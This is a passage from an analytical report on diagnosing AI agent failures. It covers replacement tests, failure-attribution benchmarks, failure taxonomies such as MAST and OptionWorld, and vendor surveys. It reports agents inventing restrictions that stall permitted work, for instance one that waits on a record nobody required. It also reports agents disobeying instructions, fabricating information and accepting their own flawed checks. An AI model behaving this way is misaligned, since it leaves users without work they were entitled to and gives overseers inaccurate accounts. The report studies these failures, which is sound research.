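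The difference arises because repairing the instructions alone adds 5 points and repairing the context alone adds 10, while the other 25 of the 40 points appear only when both repairs are in place. For example, an instruction to follow the company's definition of a customer does little good if the model doesn't have the definition, and the model may not use the definition unless somebody tells it to.

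One solution is to average over the possible orders:

instructions = (5 + 30) / 2 = 17.5 points

context = (10 + 35) / 2 = 22.5 points

These averages add up to 40. Game theorists call them Shapley values, and *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) applies the same calculation to steps in an agent's run that affect one another. The method treats the causes consistently, but its equal split of the shared 25 points is a convention about fairness. No experiment could show that 12.5 of those points belong to the instructions.

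For most decisions, the original four success rates are more useful than the averages of 17.5 and 22.5 points. A company that can afford only one repair should add the context, which brings success to 60%, compared with 55% for clearer instructions alone. If it can afford both, it should compare their total cost with the full 40-point gain. If it already has both and wants to save money, removing the clearer instructions would lower success by 30 points, and removing the context would lower it by 35.

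The number of tests grows quickly with the number of causes. Testing every combination of repairs for the five direct causes would require 32 (2⁵) versions of the system, or 640 runs at 20 runs each. An investigator can save time by testing each repair alone, testing all of them together, and then removing one at a time from the fully repaired system. This won't reveal every interaction, but it will often show that one exists.

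### How accurately do models read traces?

Replacement tests take time, so researchers have tried to automate reading traces. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a dataset for this purpose called Who&When. It has 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which several agents worked together. For each run, a model has to name the agent responsible and the step with the decisive error.

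In the dataset, an error is decisive if correcting that step would have turned failure into success. If several steps qualify, the earliest counts. Three experts read the logs, judged which correction would have worked and discussed the cases they were unsure of. Nobody tested these judgments by making the corrections and rerunning the tasks. The experts spent about 84 hours on the labels and marked 15 to 30% of their own as uncertain.

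The table shows the best results from the original study and from *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). The *DeFA* method maps which steps used the results of earlier ones, then traces suspected errors through this map.

| Study and dataset | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Deng and colleagues, Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues, text runs from Who&When Pro | 85.4% | 80.3% |

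The 2025 result for steps was barely better than guessing, which would have been right about 12% of the time, averaged the same way. The improvement since then seems to come more from the method than from newer models. GLM-5.2, the model behind Deng and colleagues' best result, was right only 17.9% of the time when they gave it a whole Who&When log and simply asked for the decisive step.

Who&When Pro has more reliable labels. According to *ReCast* (2026), it was built by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping the run only if the error made it fail, so the inserted error is known to have been enough to cause the failure. But inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the 80.3% may not apply to a company's own traces.

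Some of the apparent mistakes on Who&When are probably due to unclear labels. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of its cases and found the correct label uncertain in 14. Some runs contained several separate attempts at the task, each with its own error. In others, one agent gave a bad instruction and another responded to it badly. GPT-5 matched the dataset's label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones.

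Even correctly identifying the step that went wrong doesn't identify the direct cause. In the lost-customers example, the error appears in the trace where the assistant counts the trials, whichever direct cause was responsible. Deng and colleagues also used their method to classify the type of failure on Who&When Pro. It was right at most 41.0% of the time, about half as often as it found the correct step.

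Trace labels are still useful for deciding what to test first. Zhang and colleagues found that all three of their methods correctly identified which agent in one system caused the most failures, although the methods were often wrong about individual runs.

### Was the context missing or unused?

Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, tried to separate two failures that are easy to confuse. "Insufficient context" means essential information was missing from the model's input, while "context miss" means the agent overlooked information that was there. A company would respond to the first by supplying the missing information, and to the second by shortening the input or changing the model.

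AgentScope converts a trace into a graph of steps and uses a language model to check it for ten types of failure. It then selects the failure that best explains the bad result. The researchers tested it on 303 runs in which they had deliberately caused failures, so they knew the correct labels.

| | AgentScope | A language model reading the whole trace |
|---|---|---|
| Correct type of failure | 42–46% | 18–21% |
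| Correct step | 28–31% | 2–4% |

AgentScope is much better than the simple method but still names the wrong type more than half the time. The scoring may overstate its accuracy, because a method gets credit if any of the types it lists for a run is correct. The paper doesn't report separate accuracy for insufficient context and context miss, so its results don't show how well the tool tells the two apart.

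The tool's working definition of insufficient context is also narrower than a context gap. It applies only when the agent reports that information is missing and the information is in fact absent. The definition therefore excludes the harmful context gaps described earlier, in which a guess looks like an answer. An assistant that confidently answers 460, for example, has not reported that anything is missing. AgentScope might even classify this answer as a context miss, because that category includes firm conclusions for which the agent cites no evidence. A replacement test would detect these context gaps, since adding the missing rule would change the result.

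### Testing repairs on cloud diagnosis agents

In *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) first labelled traces and then tested some repairs. Their agents had to work out why large online services had failed, using measurements and logs from the services' computers. One agent, the controller, planned the investigation and sent written instructions to another, the executor, which wrote and ran the code.

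Five models each tried to diagnose 335 incidents, making 1,675 runs in total. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly identified the faulty component, the time and the reason in 12.5% of cases. A language model then labelled 12 kinds of mistake in the traces of the runs, and the researchers checked its labels. The agent misinterpreted the data it had retrieved in 71.2% of runs, and failed to examine relevant components or measurements in 63.9%.

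The researchers tried two new prompts with Claude Sonnet 4 on 70 incidents at a bank. One required the agent to form hypotheses about every category of measurement, and the other warned it about the common faults. The first prompt made the agent look at more of the data, but neither prompt meaningfully improved its diagnoses, and it continued to misread what it found. The agent mentioned the warnings in its reasoning and then made the same mistakes.

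Changing the messages between the agents had a clearer effect. The executor returned its code and full results, including error messages, instead of only a summary, and the controller shared its full analysis in return. The rate of communication faults, such as code that did not match the controller's instructions, fell with all four models tested, by about 15 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 14 for GPT-5 mini.

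Communication faults fell sharply, but correct diagnoses rose only slightly. On a set of 41 bank incidents, GPT-5 mini went from none correct to two, Gemini 2.5 Pro from one to three, and Solar Pro 2 from two to three. The paper reports no repeated runs, so increases this small could be chance. One would also expect small increases if the agents communicated better but misreading the data still spoiled most runs.

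Kim and colleagues conclude that the most common faults come from the design the agents share, because the faults appeared with all five models. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but the five models could also share a weakness. To test it, the researchers would have to keep the same model and change only the part of the design they think causes the misreading, for example by adding a program that checks each interpretation against the raw data. They proposed such a check but did not build one. They also tested the new prompts and the richer messages separately, so the prompts might still help once the agents have access to each other's work.

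## Which causes are most common in the failures that have been counted?

Few researchers have run replacement tests on large numbers of failures. The larger published counts come from people or models that read finished traces and labelled what went wrong, so the counts have the weaknesses of that method. They also differ on which cause is most common, partly because the agents did different work and partly because each team defined its categories differently.

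### One cause for each of 170 failed runs

Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTRX*, made the count that is easiest to interpret, because they gave each failed run a single cause. The team, mostly from Microsoft, collected 170 failed runs from four settings:

- In 39 runs, an agent using GPT-4o served customers of the simulated online shop in τ-bench.
- Another 42 came from Flash, a group of agents that follow a troubleshooting guide to diagnose recurring faults in cloud services.
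- In 44 runs of a system called Magentic-One, a lead agent directed others that browsed the web, opened files and ran code.
- The last 45 were a mixture of software, mathematics and web tasks from two earlier datasets, MAST and Who&When.

Annotators read each run step by step and marked every point where the agent failed to make progress. They then chose the critical failure, the first error from which the run did not recover, and gave it one of nine labels. The work took 62.5 hours, or about 22 minutes per run. Three people independently labelled 30 runs from the first three settings and almost always agreed (average kappa 0.89).

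The table shows the share of critical failures with each label, as a percentage of the failed runs in that setting.

| Critical failure | Simulated shop | Cloud incidents | Web and files | Mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed details were missing ("under-specified intent") | 33.3 | 19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent misread a tool's output | 20.5 | 33.3 | 34.1 | 33.3 |
| Agent did not follow its instructions or plan | 20.5 | 23.8 | 18.2 | 33.3 |
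| Agent misunderstood the goal | 15.4 | 0 | 9.1 | 6.7 |
| Agent invented, altered or left out information | 2.6 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 17.8 |
| No tool existed for the request | 5.1 | 0 | 6.8 | 2.2 |
| A safety rule or website blocked the agent | 0 | 0 | 20.5 | 2.2 |
| A connection or service failed | 2.6 | 14.3 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Agent made an invalid tool call | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 |

The last column adds up to only 98%, so one of its 45 runs seems to be missing from the published figures.

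Missing details were the most common cause in the shop, but that label covers more than badly worded requests. According to the annotators' checklist, it applies when the agent lacked a specific detail, such as a date, an address or a product version, and either went ahead without it or did not ask for it. For example, a customer exchanging a shirt might not say which size she wants, which is a specification gap, or the agent might lack her current address, which is closer to a context gap, though the agent could have asked her for either.

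The zeros in the last two columns probably reflect how people write benchmarks. Benchmark writers need questions whose answers somebody can check, so they have good reason to include every necessary detail, while a manager who asks a colleague to "look into our competitors" has no such reason.

Five of the labels are close to the earlier definition of a model error: misreading output, not following instructions, misunderstanding the goal, inventing information and making an invalid tool call. Together they account for about 59% of the critical failures in the shop, 67% in the cloud incidents, 70% in the web and file tasks, and 93% in the mixed tasks. By this rough matching, most critical failures in every setting happened even though the agent had what it needed.

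However, the labels make that result more likely. None of them covers a false record or a search that returned the wrong document, so the annotators had no obvious label for an agent that correctly read an outdated page and acted on it. An agent that considered only part of a tool's output counts as having misread it, even if a better search would have put the important part first.

### Why the four settings don't add up to one answer

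Across all 170 runs, missing details caused 21 critical failures (12%), misread output caused 52 (31%), and failure to follow instructions or a plan caused 41 (24%). These percentages depend on how many runs the researchers took from each setting, so they are not a general result. If the researchers had included 390 failures from the shop instead of 39, with the same mix of causes, missing details would have caused 138 of 521 failures (26%), even with no change in how the agents behaved.

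A company with a customer service agent would learn more from the shop's column than from the total. But the 33% in that column is only 13 of 39 runs, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 50%.

These percentages also don't show how often agents fail. Barke and colleagues report the number of attempts only for the shop, where the agent tried 115 tasks and failed 39. Missing details therefore caused the agent to fail about 11% of all its tasks there. The data for the other three settings include only failed runs, so a cause with a large share there might still be rare.

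Counting only one failure per run also affects the result. The annotators marked 295 failures in the 44 Magentic-One runs, almost seven per run. One run had 22, many of them repeats, because the web-browsing agent kept failing to find information for the date it had been given. If the researchers had counted every marked failure, that run would have had as much influence as 22 runs with one failure each. Counting only the critical failure avoids this, but it leaves out earlier mistakes that may have made the critical one more likely. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) instead allows several labels for each failure, because causes can interact.

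Barke and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5 could replace the human annotators. In the shop runs, it correctly labelled no cases of missing details in three rounds of testing. When given a list of the rules each run had broken, it correctly labelled every case of misread output, but still none of missing details. A company that used such a model to sort its failures could easily overlook the most common cause. The weakness may affect other counts, because models often do the labelling when there are too many traces for people to read.

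### What the largest category in MAST contains

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger count that is often quoted. Its list, MAST, has 14 failure types, or modes, in three categories. The current version of the paper covers 1,642 traces from seven systems in which several agents work together, including ChatDev, where agents play the roles in a software company.

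The researchers developed the list by reading more than 150 traces. When three annotators first used it on the same five traces, their kappa was only 0.24. They rewrote the definitions together and repeated the exercise until kappa reached 0.88, so the final figure comes from people who had already discussed their disagreements. OpenAI's o1 model then labelled most of the traces. Its kappa with the experts was 0.77, which is good overall but doesn't show how well o1 recognised each failure mode. The agents ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3, which are now old.

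The largest category accounts for about 44% of the labels. An earlier version of the paper called it "specification issues", and many readers took the name to mean that unclear requests cause almost half of all failures. The table shows the category's five failure modes.

| Mode | Share of all labels |
|---|---|
| Agent repeats steps it has already completed | 15.7% |
| Agent doesn't recognise that the task is complete | 12.4% |
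| Agent disobeys the task's instructions | 11.8% |
| Agent loses part of the conversation's history | 2.8% |
| Agent acts outside its assigned role | 1.5% |

None of these modes describes an ambiguous request. Disobeying an explicit instruction is normally a model error. The mode closest to a specification gap is failing to ask for clarification, which has 6.8% of the labels. It belongs to a different category, which covers problems between agents.

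The category's name has changed. *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, an early workshop version, called it "specification ambiguities and misalignment". The April 2025 version called it "specification issues", and the current name is "system design issues". The older names make some sense to an engineer, because a developer has to specify each agent's role and when it should stop, but a manager who reads "specification issues" will probably think of the requests her staff type.

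The current name suggests different repairs. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which lists the same shares, proposes using ordinary software to track an agent's progress, decide when the run should end and check the result. It claims that this eliminates the system design failures and the third category, verification failures. That claim is probably too strong. Software can stop an agent that repeats the same step ten times, but it is much less clear how it could make a model obey every instruction.

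The percentages are also shares of labels, not of failed runs. If ten runs failed and each contained repeated steps and four other failure modes, repeated steps would make up only 20% of the labels, even though they occurred in every run.

The shares depend on the sample and the labels. Two diagrams in the April 2025 version give 37% and 42% for "specification issues", and 31% and 21% for verification. Barke and colleagues later ran their automated method on 1,022 of the MAST traces. Its most common label was failure to follow instructions or a plan, whereas the most common single mode in MAST is repeated steps. The agents' behaviour was the same in both cases, so the "most common cause" in these traces depends partly on the list of labels used.

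### Where the "79%" comes from

Shah (2025), in *Multi-Agent AI Systems*, states that specification and coordination problems cause 79% of breakdowns in live use. The guide appears on the website of Augment Code, which sells a product for managing agents through written specifications. Hayes goes further in the headline *79% of Multi-Agent Failures Are Specification Problems*, which counts the coordination problems as specification problems too.

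The number comes from adding two MAST categories in the April 2025 version:

41.77% (specification issues) + 36.94% (misalignment between agents) = 78.71%

The sum is correct, but it doesn't support either claim. The traces came from test tasks such as programming exercises and mathematics problems, not from live business systems. Shah makes the same mistake with the systems' failure rates, presenting a benchmark range of 41% to 86.7% as production results. The 79% is also a share of labels, not of breakdowns. The two categories' current shares add up to 76.5%.

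A milder version of the claim appears in research papers. *ToMAS* (2026) describes most of the failures in MAST as defects of specification and coordination rather than weaknesses of the underlying model. Cemri and colleagues themselves conjecture that better models alone won't solve the problems, and compare the systems to organisations in which capable people fail because the structure is bad. The labels can't show whether this is right, because a trace with repeated steps looks much the same whether the developer wrote a poor stopping rule or the model failed to follow a good one.

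### What happened when the researchers repaired a system

Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair ChatDev, and the results provide more direct evidence. The system originally completed 8 of 32 programming tasks (25.0%). It completed 11 (34.4%) with clearer descriptions of the agents' roles and 13 (40.6%) with a change to how the agents worked together. The often quoted gains of 9.4% and 15.6% are percentage points, or three and five more tasks.

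These gains are small enough to be due to chance. By the approximation given earlier for replacement tests, reliably detecting a rise from 25% to 41% would require about 140 tasks with the repair and 140 without it.

The result still gives a rough check on the popular reading of MAST, that unclear instructions caused 44% of the failures. If that were right, correcting the instructions should have rescued about 10 or 11 of the 24 failed tasks, but clearer roles rescued a net three. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers didn't rewrite everything in the instructions and some tasks may have needed several repairs. But the category with the 44% share once had "specification" in its name, and that alone is not a good reason for a company to expect better prompts to remove 44% of its failures.

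### Do stronger models fail in different ways?

Running different models in the same agent design can test whether the design causes the failures. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) compared three models that used the same agent program. On ITBench, a benchmark of computer operations, the agents had to find out why a cloud system had failed. The researchers labelled 310 traces with the failure modes from MAST.

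| | Gemini 3 Flash | Kimi K2 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces | 100 | 105 | 105 |
| Average recall (share of the real causes that the agent named) | 75.5% | 28.6% | 12.4% |
| Failure modes per failed run | 2.6 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Traces with lost conversation history | 0% | 7% | 24% |

The strongest model averaged 2.6 failure modes per failed run, about half as many as the weakest. Its failures should be easier to repair because there are fewer problems to separate. Sebin and colleagues describe these failures as typically isolated, but an average of 2.6 fits that description only loosely.

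The results also suggest that "system design issues" can depend on the model. Lost history belongs to that category, yet with the same agent program it occurred in almost a quarter of the GPT-OSS-120B traces and none of the Gemini 3 Flash traces. A better design might have helped the weaker model, but using a different model also avoided the problem.

For Gemini 3 Flash, the main difference between failed and successful runs was incorrect verification, where an agent checks its work and wrongly accepts it. This was 52% more common in the failed runs. Part of that difference follows from the definition, because an agent that submits a wrong diagnosis after checking it must have checked it badly. The diagnosis was already wrong by then, so the bad check may explain why the agent missed the error but not how the error arose. In this respect, incorrect verification resembles an evaluation gap.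 The article is inconsistent about how serious this mode is, listing it once as the most prominent fatal flaw and once among the flaws agents can recover from.

Some failure modes did little harm. Kimi K2 repeated steps in more than 90% of its successful runs, probably because diagnosing a fault often requires querying the same measurement several times to see whether the service has stabilised. Repeated steps are the most common mode in MAST, so a large part of its largest category may describe behaviour that didn't cause a failure.

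Sebin and colleagues recommend that developers make an agent show evidence, such as a cleared alert, before it can finish. That seems sensible whatever caused the failure. The evidence for how the mix of failures changes is weaker, because Sebin and colleagues studied three models on one kind of work and don't say whether people or a model assigned the labels. Gemini 3 Flash was also no longer among the strongest models by October 2026.

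A better model can change a cause's share of failures even when it doesn't affect that cause. In the simulated shop, 13 of the 39 failures came from missing details and 23 from approximate model errors. If a better model made 12 fewer errors and everything else stayed the same, missing details would cause 13 of 27 failures, raising their share from 33% to 48%. The number of failures from missing details could also fall if the better model asked more questions.

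### Newer models as personal assistants

*OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models released that year, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. The benchmark simulates eight people's affairs over 60 days, and the assistant has to discover 24 problems for each person without being told about them. In one problem, an insurer reports that a premium is unpaid, although an earlier bank receipt shows the payment. The assistant has to connect the two records, consult both parties once it has permission, and take an action by day 37 that the user has approved.

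Six systems attempted each simulation three times, for a total of 3,456 attempts and 2,096 failures. The researchers set aside 160 failures that resulted only from normal limits, such as a daily quota of actions. A language model proposed one main cause for each of the other 1,936, and people checked every proposal against the trace. The table shows each cause as a percentage of each system's labelled failures.

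| System | Successful attempts | Information gap | Poor choice of action | Self-imposed restriction | Other errors | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.6 | 46.9 | 10.4 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 38.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48.3 | 18.6 | 16.2 | 20.6 | 15.6 | 29.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1 | 46.3 | 10.1 | 23.4 | 5.2 | 15.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 35.8 | 24.9 | 12.9 | 29.8 | 13.6 | 18.8 |
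| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.7 | 35.2 | 23.4 | 9.3 | 9.0 | 23.1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6 | 13.7 | 47.7 | 22.3 | 4.6 | 11.8 |
| All six | 39.4 | 30.2 | 21.3 | 18.9 | 8.4 | 21.3 |

Poor choices of action include doing nothing when a permitted step was available. In one run, Gemini detected that a food inspection overlapped with a pickup and tried to ask about it, but the contact was away. Five days later, the contact was available and the deadline was still a week away, but Gemini did not ask again.

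A self-imposed restriction is a condition that the agent invents. For example, after a request for a rent review was rejected, Qwen guessed that another record was missing, though nothing in the rejection required one. It saved a note to retry once the record arrived, and five days later it reported that it was still waiting.

The causes of failure varied widely between systems. Information gaps caused almost half of the labelled failures for Fable and Astra, but only 13.7% for Grok, whose main problem was choosing or adjusting its actions. Fable and Qwen had similar success rates but needed different repairs.

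A cause's share of failures can be a poor guide to how often it occurs. Each system made 576 attempts. Information gaps caused about 170 failures for Fable, or 30% of its attempts, and about 99 for Astra, or 17%. They still account for almost the same share of each system's failures, because Astra also made far fewer mistakes of other kinds. Astra ran in a different agent program from the other five systems, so comparing it with them doesn't compare the models alone.

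Nobody could assign a cause to 412 of the failures, including 39% of Astra's. If all of Astra's unclassified failures were information gaps, information gaps would account for 86% of its failures instead of 47%. The same assumption would raise Grok's share from 14% to about 26%. That is still below 47%, so Grok's share is lower than Astra's however the unclassified failures are assigned.

### Why an information gap is usually not a context gap

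In OptionWorld, the facts involved in an "information gap" were generally available in the simulated records, so the term does not usually mean missing context. Failing to look up a fact is closer to a retrieval error, while reading it but not combining it with another suggests a model error. The category also includes cases where the agent did not keep a fact for later decisions, which is similar to losing facts when software summarises a long run.

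The repeated attempts support this interpretation. Five of the systems used the same agent program. In 425 cases, one of them failed the same problem three times, and in 305 of those cases another system solved it at least once. All five systems failed 24 of the 192 problems on every attempt, but the researchers confirmed that each of those had a solution when attempted separately. Therefore, few of the failures can have happened because the necessary facts were unavailable.

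The size of the information-gap category also depends on the decision to give each failure one label. The researchers separately checked whether the agent had obtained all the main facts before the deadline, and found that it had not in 1,058 of the 2,096 failures (50%). Yet only 30% of the labelled failures count as information gaps. For example, an agent that wrongly believes it may not contact the bank will also lack the bank's reply, so the annotators have to choose whether to label the cause as the mistaken restriction or the missing fact.

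Zhang and colleagues ran some replacement tests of the kind that would settle such cases. They restored three failed Gemini runs to a saved point and supplied the missing facts. Two of the runs had failed in all three attempts without the facts and succeeded in all three with them. Most results for the other run were too uncertain to score. In another test, they gave an older model, Qwen3-Max, a note that falsely said it was not allowed to contact another party. The model made a permitted inquiry in 5 of 60 attempts with the false note and in all 60 with a corrected one. These tests show that missing facts and false restrictions can stop an assistant, but not how often this happens, because the researchers chose the situations.

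Following up unpaid bills and conflicting appointments is much like office administration. But the simulated people in OptionWorld had no finance department with its own definition of a customer, and no colleagues who knew an unwritten rule. The share of information gaps in OptionWorld is therefore weak evidence of how often that kind of knowledge is missing at work.

### How the labels compare

None of these four studies has a label for data errors, but false records aren't necessarily rare. The studies count a run only if it fails a check, and in many benchmarks the expected answer comes from the same records that the agent reads. An agent that repeats a false record would then pass. For the same reason, the studies can't count evaluation gaps in their own tests.

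Search failures are also hard to see in most of these counts, but Spörer measured retrieval directly in a test on financial reports and attributed 49% of failures to it. A cause may be missing from a table only because the researchers did not look for it.

The table converts each study's labels into the five direct causes. Most conversions are approximate, and one label often covers several causes.

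| | AgentRx, Barke and colleagues | MAST, Cemri and colleagues | ITBench, Sebin and colleagues | OptionWorld, Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Simulated shop, cloud incidents, web research, mixed tasks | Programming, mathematics and general tasks for teams of agents | Diagnosis of faults in cloud systems | Simulated personal affairs over 60 days |
| Models | GPT-4o in the shop, various models elsewhere | Older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 | Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, GPT-OSS-120B | Six systems with 2026 models |
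| Labeller | People | Mostly o1, compared with experts on a sample | Not stated | A model, with people checking every label |
| Specification gap | Part of "under-specified intent" | Part of "fail to ask for clarification" | As in MAST | No label |
| Context gap | Part of "under-specified intent" | Part of "loss of conversation history" | As in MAST | Part of "information gap" (facts not kept) |
| Retrieval error | No label, but some cases may count as misread output | No label | No label | Part of "information gap" (facts never looked up) |
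| Data error | No label | No label | No label | No label |
| Model error | Misread output, ignored instructions, misunderstood goals, invented information, invalid tool calls | Disobeyed instructions, actions that contradict the agent's reasoning, some repeated steps | As in MAST | Facts not combined, poor choice of action, self-imposed restrictions, other errors |
| Outside the five causes | Missing tools, blocked access, failed connections | Poor stopping rules and other faults in the agent program | As in MAST | Quotas and permission limits, which the researchers excluded |
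| What the study could not detect | False records that the agent read correctly; failure rates outside the shop | Whether a mode caused the failure; false records | Whether a mode caused the failure; false records | Unwritten knowledge in an organisation; the cause of 21% of labelled failures |

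## What do company surveys and public incidents add?

Managers in thousands of organisations have answered surveys about why AI disappoints at work, and a few bad outputs have led to court cases or official statements. Unlike most benchmark counts, this evidence comes from real workplaces, but it seldom includes a trace of what the system did.

### Outputs, projects and barriers

A bad output is one piece of work, while a failed project is a whole system that a company cancels, never releases or judges not worth the money. A barrier is anything a manager names in a survey as holding the company back.

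A company can have any one of these without the others. If the invented company's assistant always returned the correct 400, but the director needed the figure only four times a year, the company might cancel it as too expensive. If the assistant always returned 460 and nobody noticed, the company would probably call it a success. A manager who knows the customer database is a mess might name data quality as a barrier before any system has used it.

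TechTarget's *Context is king as agents evolve, but problems persist* argues that agents need context to produce accurate outputs, and illustrates this with the share of AI projects that reach production. In one survey it cites, only a quarter of organisations had moved 40% of their AI experiments into production. The article concludes that more AI projects fail than succeed. But companies run experiments partly to find out which ideas to drop, and the survey figure doesn't show whether any output was wrong.

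### From "unclear value" to "unclear goals"

In November 2026, SnapLogic, which sells software for connecting AI agents to business systems, published a survey of 1,000 IT decision-makers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. The research firm 3GEM conducted it in July and August. According to SnapLogic's *New Research Reveals 54% of Enterprises Have Abandoned Agentic AI Projects* (2026), 54% had abandoned AI projects because the business value was unclear. The announcement doesn't include the wording of the question or the number of projects, so a company that dropped one of fifty projects counts the same as one that dropped them all.

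A day later, Hale (2026), in *'Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data'*, reported the result for the technology site TechRadar under a headline about "unclear goals". Unclear goals mean that nobody has settled what the system is for, but the result was about unclear value, where a company can't tell whether the benefits justify the cost. Of the respondents, 48% struggled, or expected to struggle, to measure the return. A reader who sees only the headline could easily mistake the 54% for evidence that vague instructions cause bad outputs.

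The survey doesn't support that reading. 90% of respondents said they trusted, or would trust, what agents produce. This doesn't show that the outputs were good, because people also trust plausible errors and some respondents were only predicting their trust. The advice about "the right data" comes from the chief technology officer of SnapLogic, which sells data connections. Yet 77% of respondents said their agents had, or would have, full or extensive access to the data and systems they needed.

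### Who blames missing context?

A survey by Latch, which publishes research on AI automation, asked about projects that had fallen short. Tilo (2026), in *Why are your AI projects failing?*, gives the main reasons that respondents named:

| Main reason the project fell short | Share of respondents with such a project |
|---|---|
| Information was inaccurate, incomplete or unavailable | 27% |
| The system didn't understand how the work is done | 17% |
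| AI couldn't connect with existing business systems | 13% |
| The technology wasn't capable enough | 8% |

Latch adds the first three together and attributes 57% of the cases to missing context. Tilo's article doesn't give the number of respondents, the exact question or the reasons behind the remaining 35%.

The 57% probably combines data errors, context gaps and retrieval errors. It could also include model errors, because a system that "didn't understand how the work is done" may have had the right rule and failed to apply it. If all of the 17% in that category were model errors, the technology's share would rise to 25% and the share for context would fall to 40%. A manager would need a replacement test to tell whether the context or the model was at fault, and there is no sign that the respondents ran any.

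The headline of O'Bannon's (2026) article for the accountancy trade press, *When AI Falls Short, Only 8% Blame the Technology, Latch Research Finds*, omits the word "project". It is accurate about what people blame, but someone could quote it as evidence that the technology causes only 8% of AI errors, which nobody measured.

Latch also asked how often a person has to correct, redo or finish the work of AI automation, which is more directly about outputs. Among respondents whose organisations use AI automation, 73% said at least sometimes, including 29% who said often or very often. These percentages count people, so they don't show what share of outputs needed this work. Someone who corrects five items in a thousand could reasonably answer "sometimes". The question also covered ordinary automation, and work that a person has to finish isn't necessarily wrong.

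Only 22% of respondents said that their written instructions completely match how the work is done. This may be the most useful result on context gaps, even though it doesn't mention AI, because people know how their own work is done but can only guess why a system failed. It suggests that the conditions for context gaps are common, but it doesn't show how often they lead to bad outputs.

### Data quality as the favourite barrier

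*The Analyst Is No Longer in the Loop*, published by DQ Channels, reports a survey about what keeps AI agents out of production. Data quality and trust were among the top three barriers for 76% of respondents, and gaps in context and lineage (the record of where data came from) were for 64%. These shares overlap because each respondent could have three top barriers, so the 76% isn't the share of failures that data problems cause. Saurabh Gupta, who wrote the article, runs The Modern Data Company, which sells a data platform, and he doesn't give the survey's sample size.

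Gupta also argues that analysts used to catch faulty data before anyone acted on it, as the analyst did in the earlier example of the unlinked renewals, but his survey didn't test this. An earlier survey of more than 540 data practitioners by The Modern Data Company (2026) gives some support for the part about faulty data. In that survey, 84% said they encounter conflicting versions of the same metric, and more than a third of respondents said they do so regularly. An assistant in such a company has many chances to pick the wrong version, but the survey doesn't show how often this happens.

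A headline can also single out one of several barriers that are about equally common. Help Net Security's *Most agentic AI projects in production have stalled over data problems* (2026) reports a survey of 4,625 IT leaders in 14 countries by Confluent, which sells software for moving live data between systems. In the survey, 69% named skills and organisational readiness as an obstacle, 68% the reliability of language models, 66% data and 65% governance. The headline attributes the stalls to data alone. The survey found that 77% of organisations with agents in production had projects stalled by any of these problems, which does not show that most of their projects had stalled or that data was the cause.

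More than two thirds of respondents in Confluent's survey worried about the models' reliability, in contrast to Latch's 8%. But Confluent let respondents name several obstacles, while Latch asked for the main reason a project fell short, so a manager could truthfully report worrying about reliability in one survey and give a different main reason in the other.

More than half of the 1,000 senior leaders in a survey by the data company Teradata named the accuracy and reliability of outputs as a barrier, according to Boston 25 News' *Companies keep spending on AI despite roadblocks on returns*. Teradata attributes the wider problem to fragmented context, but an answer of "accuracy" could cover both a model that misread a record and a record that was false.

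### What the MIT "95%" counted

The most quoted failure rate comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's NANDA project. Its summary states that 95% of organisations get no return from generative AI. The report is based on 52 interviews, 153 survey responses collected at conferences and a review of more than 300 publicly announced projects.

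According to the report, about 60% of organisations had evaluated an AI tool built for a specific task, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into successful use. "Successful" meant that users or executives reported a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. The other 95% includes the 80% that never ran a pilot. Among the organisations that did, the success rate was 5 / 20, or 25%. General tools such as ChatGPT did better, with about 40% of organisations reporting that they had deployed one.

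Critics, including Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute, objected that a small set of interviews can't support such a precise failure rate and that the definition of success was too narrow. Challapally and colleagues describe the figures as directionally accurate because they come from interviews rather than company accounts. They attribute the failures to tools that don't retain feedback or adapt to a company's context. NANDA develops infrastructure for AI agents, so it has an interest in that diagnosis.

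Jitterbit (2026), which sells automation software, repeats the figure as "95% of corporate generative AI pilots are failing" in the report on its own survey of 1,501 IT decision-makers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Brazil. Jitterbit's *Enterprise AI Automation Budgets Driving 53% Surge in use of ‘AI Workers’* (2026) announces that 78% of projects deliver moderate to high value and only 2.5% of organisations report failure or a negative return, and claims that this invalidates the earlier reports of failure. But the respondents were judging their own companies' projects, and only businesses that already used AI could take part.

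A third survey, conducted for Nasuni, which sells file storage, found that 57% of AI projects were missing their stated objectives, according to IDM's *Unstructured Data Blocks AI Outcomes*. Nasuni blames poorly managed files, although respondents named security concerns (43%) and integration (36%) as barriers more often than lack of trust in data (33%). The failure rates of 2.5%, 57% and 95% can all be accurate because each survey defines failure differently, but none of them measures how often AI produces bad outputs. For example, an assistant that always gave the right answer would still count towards MIT's 95% if nobody noticed a lasting effect on productivity or profit.

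### Engineers blame their leaders

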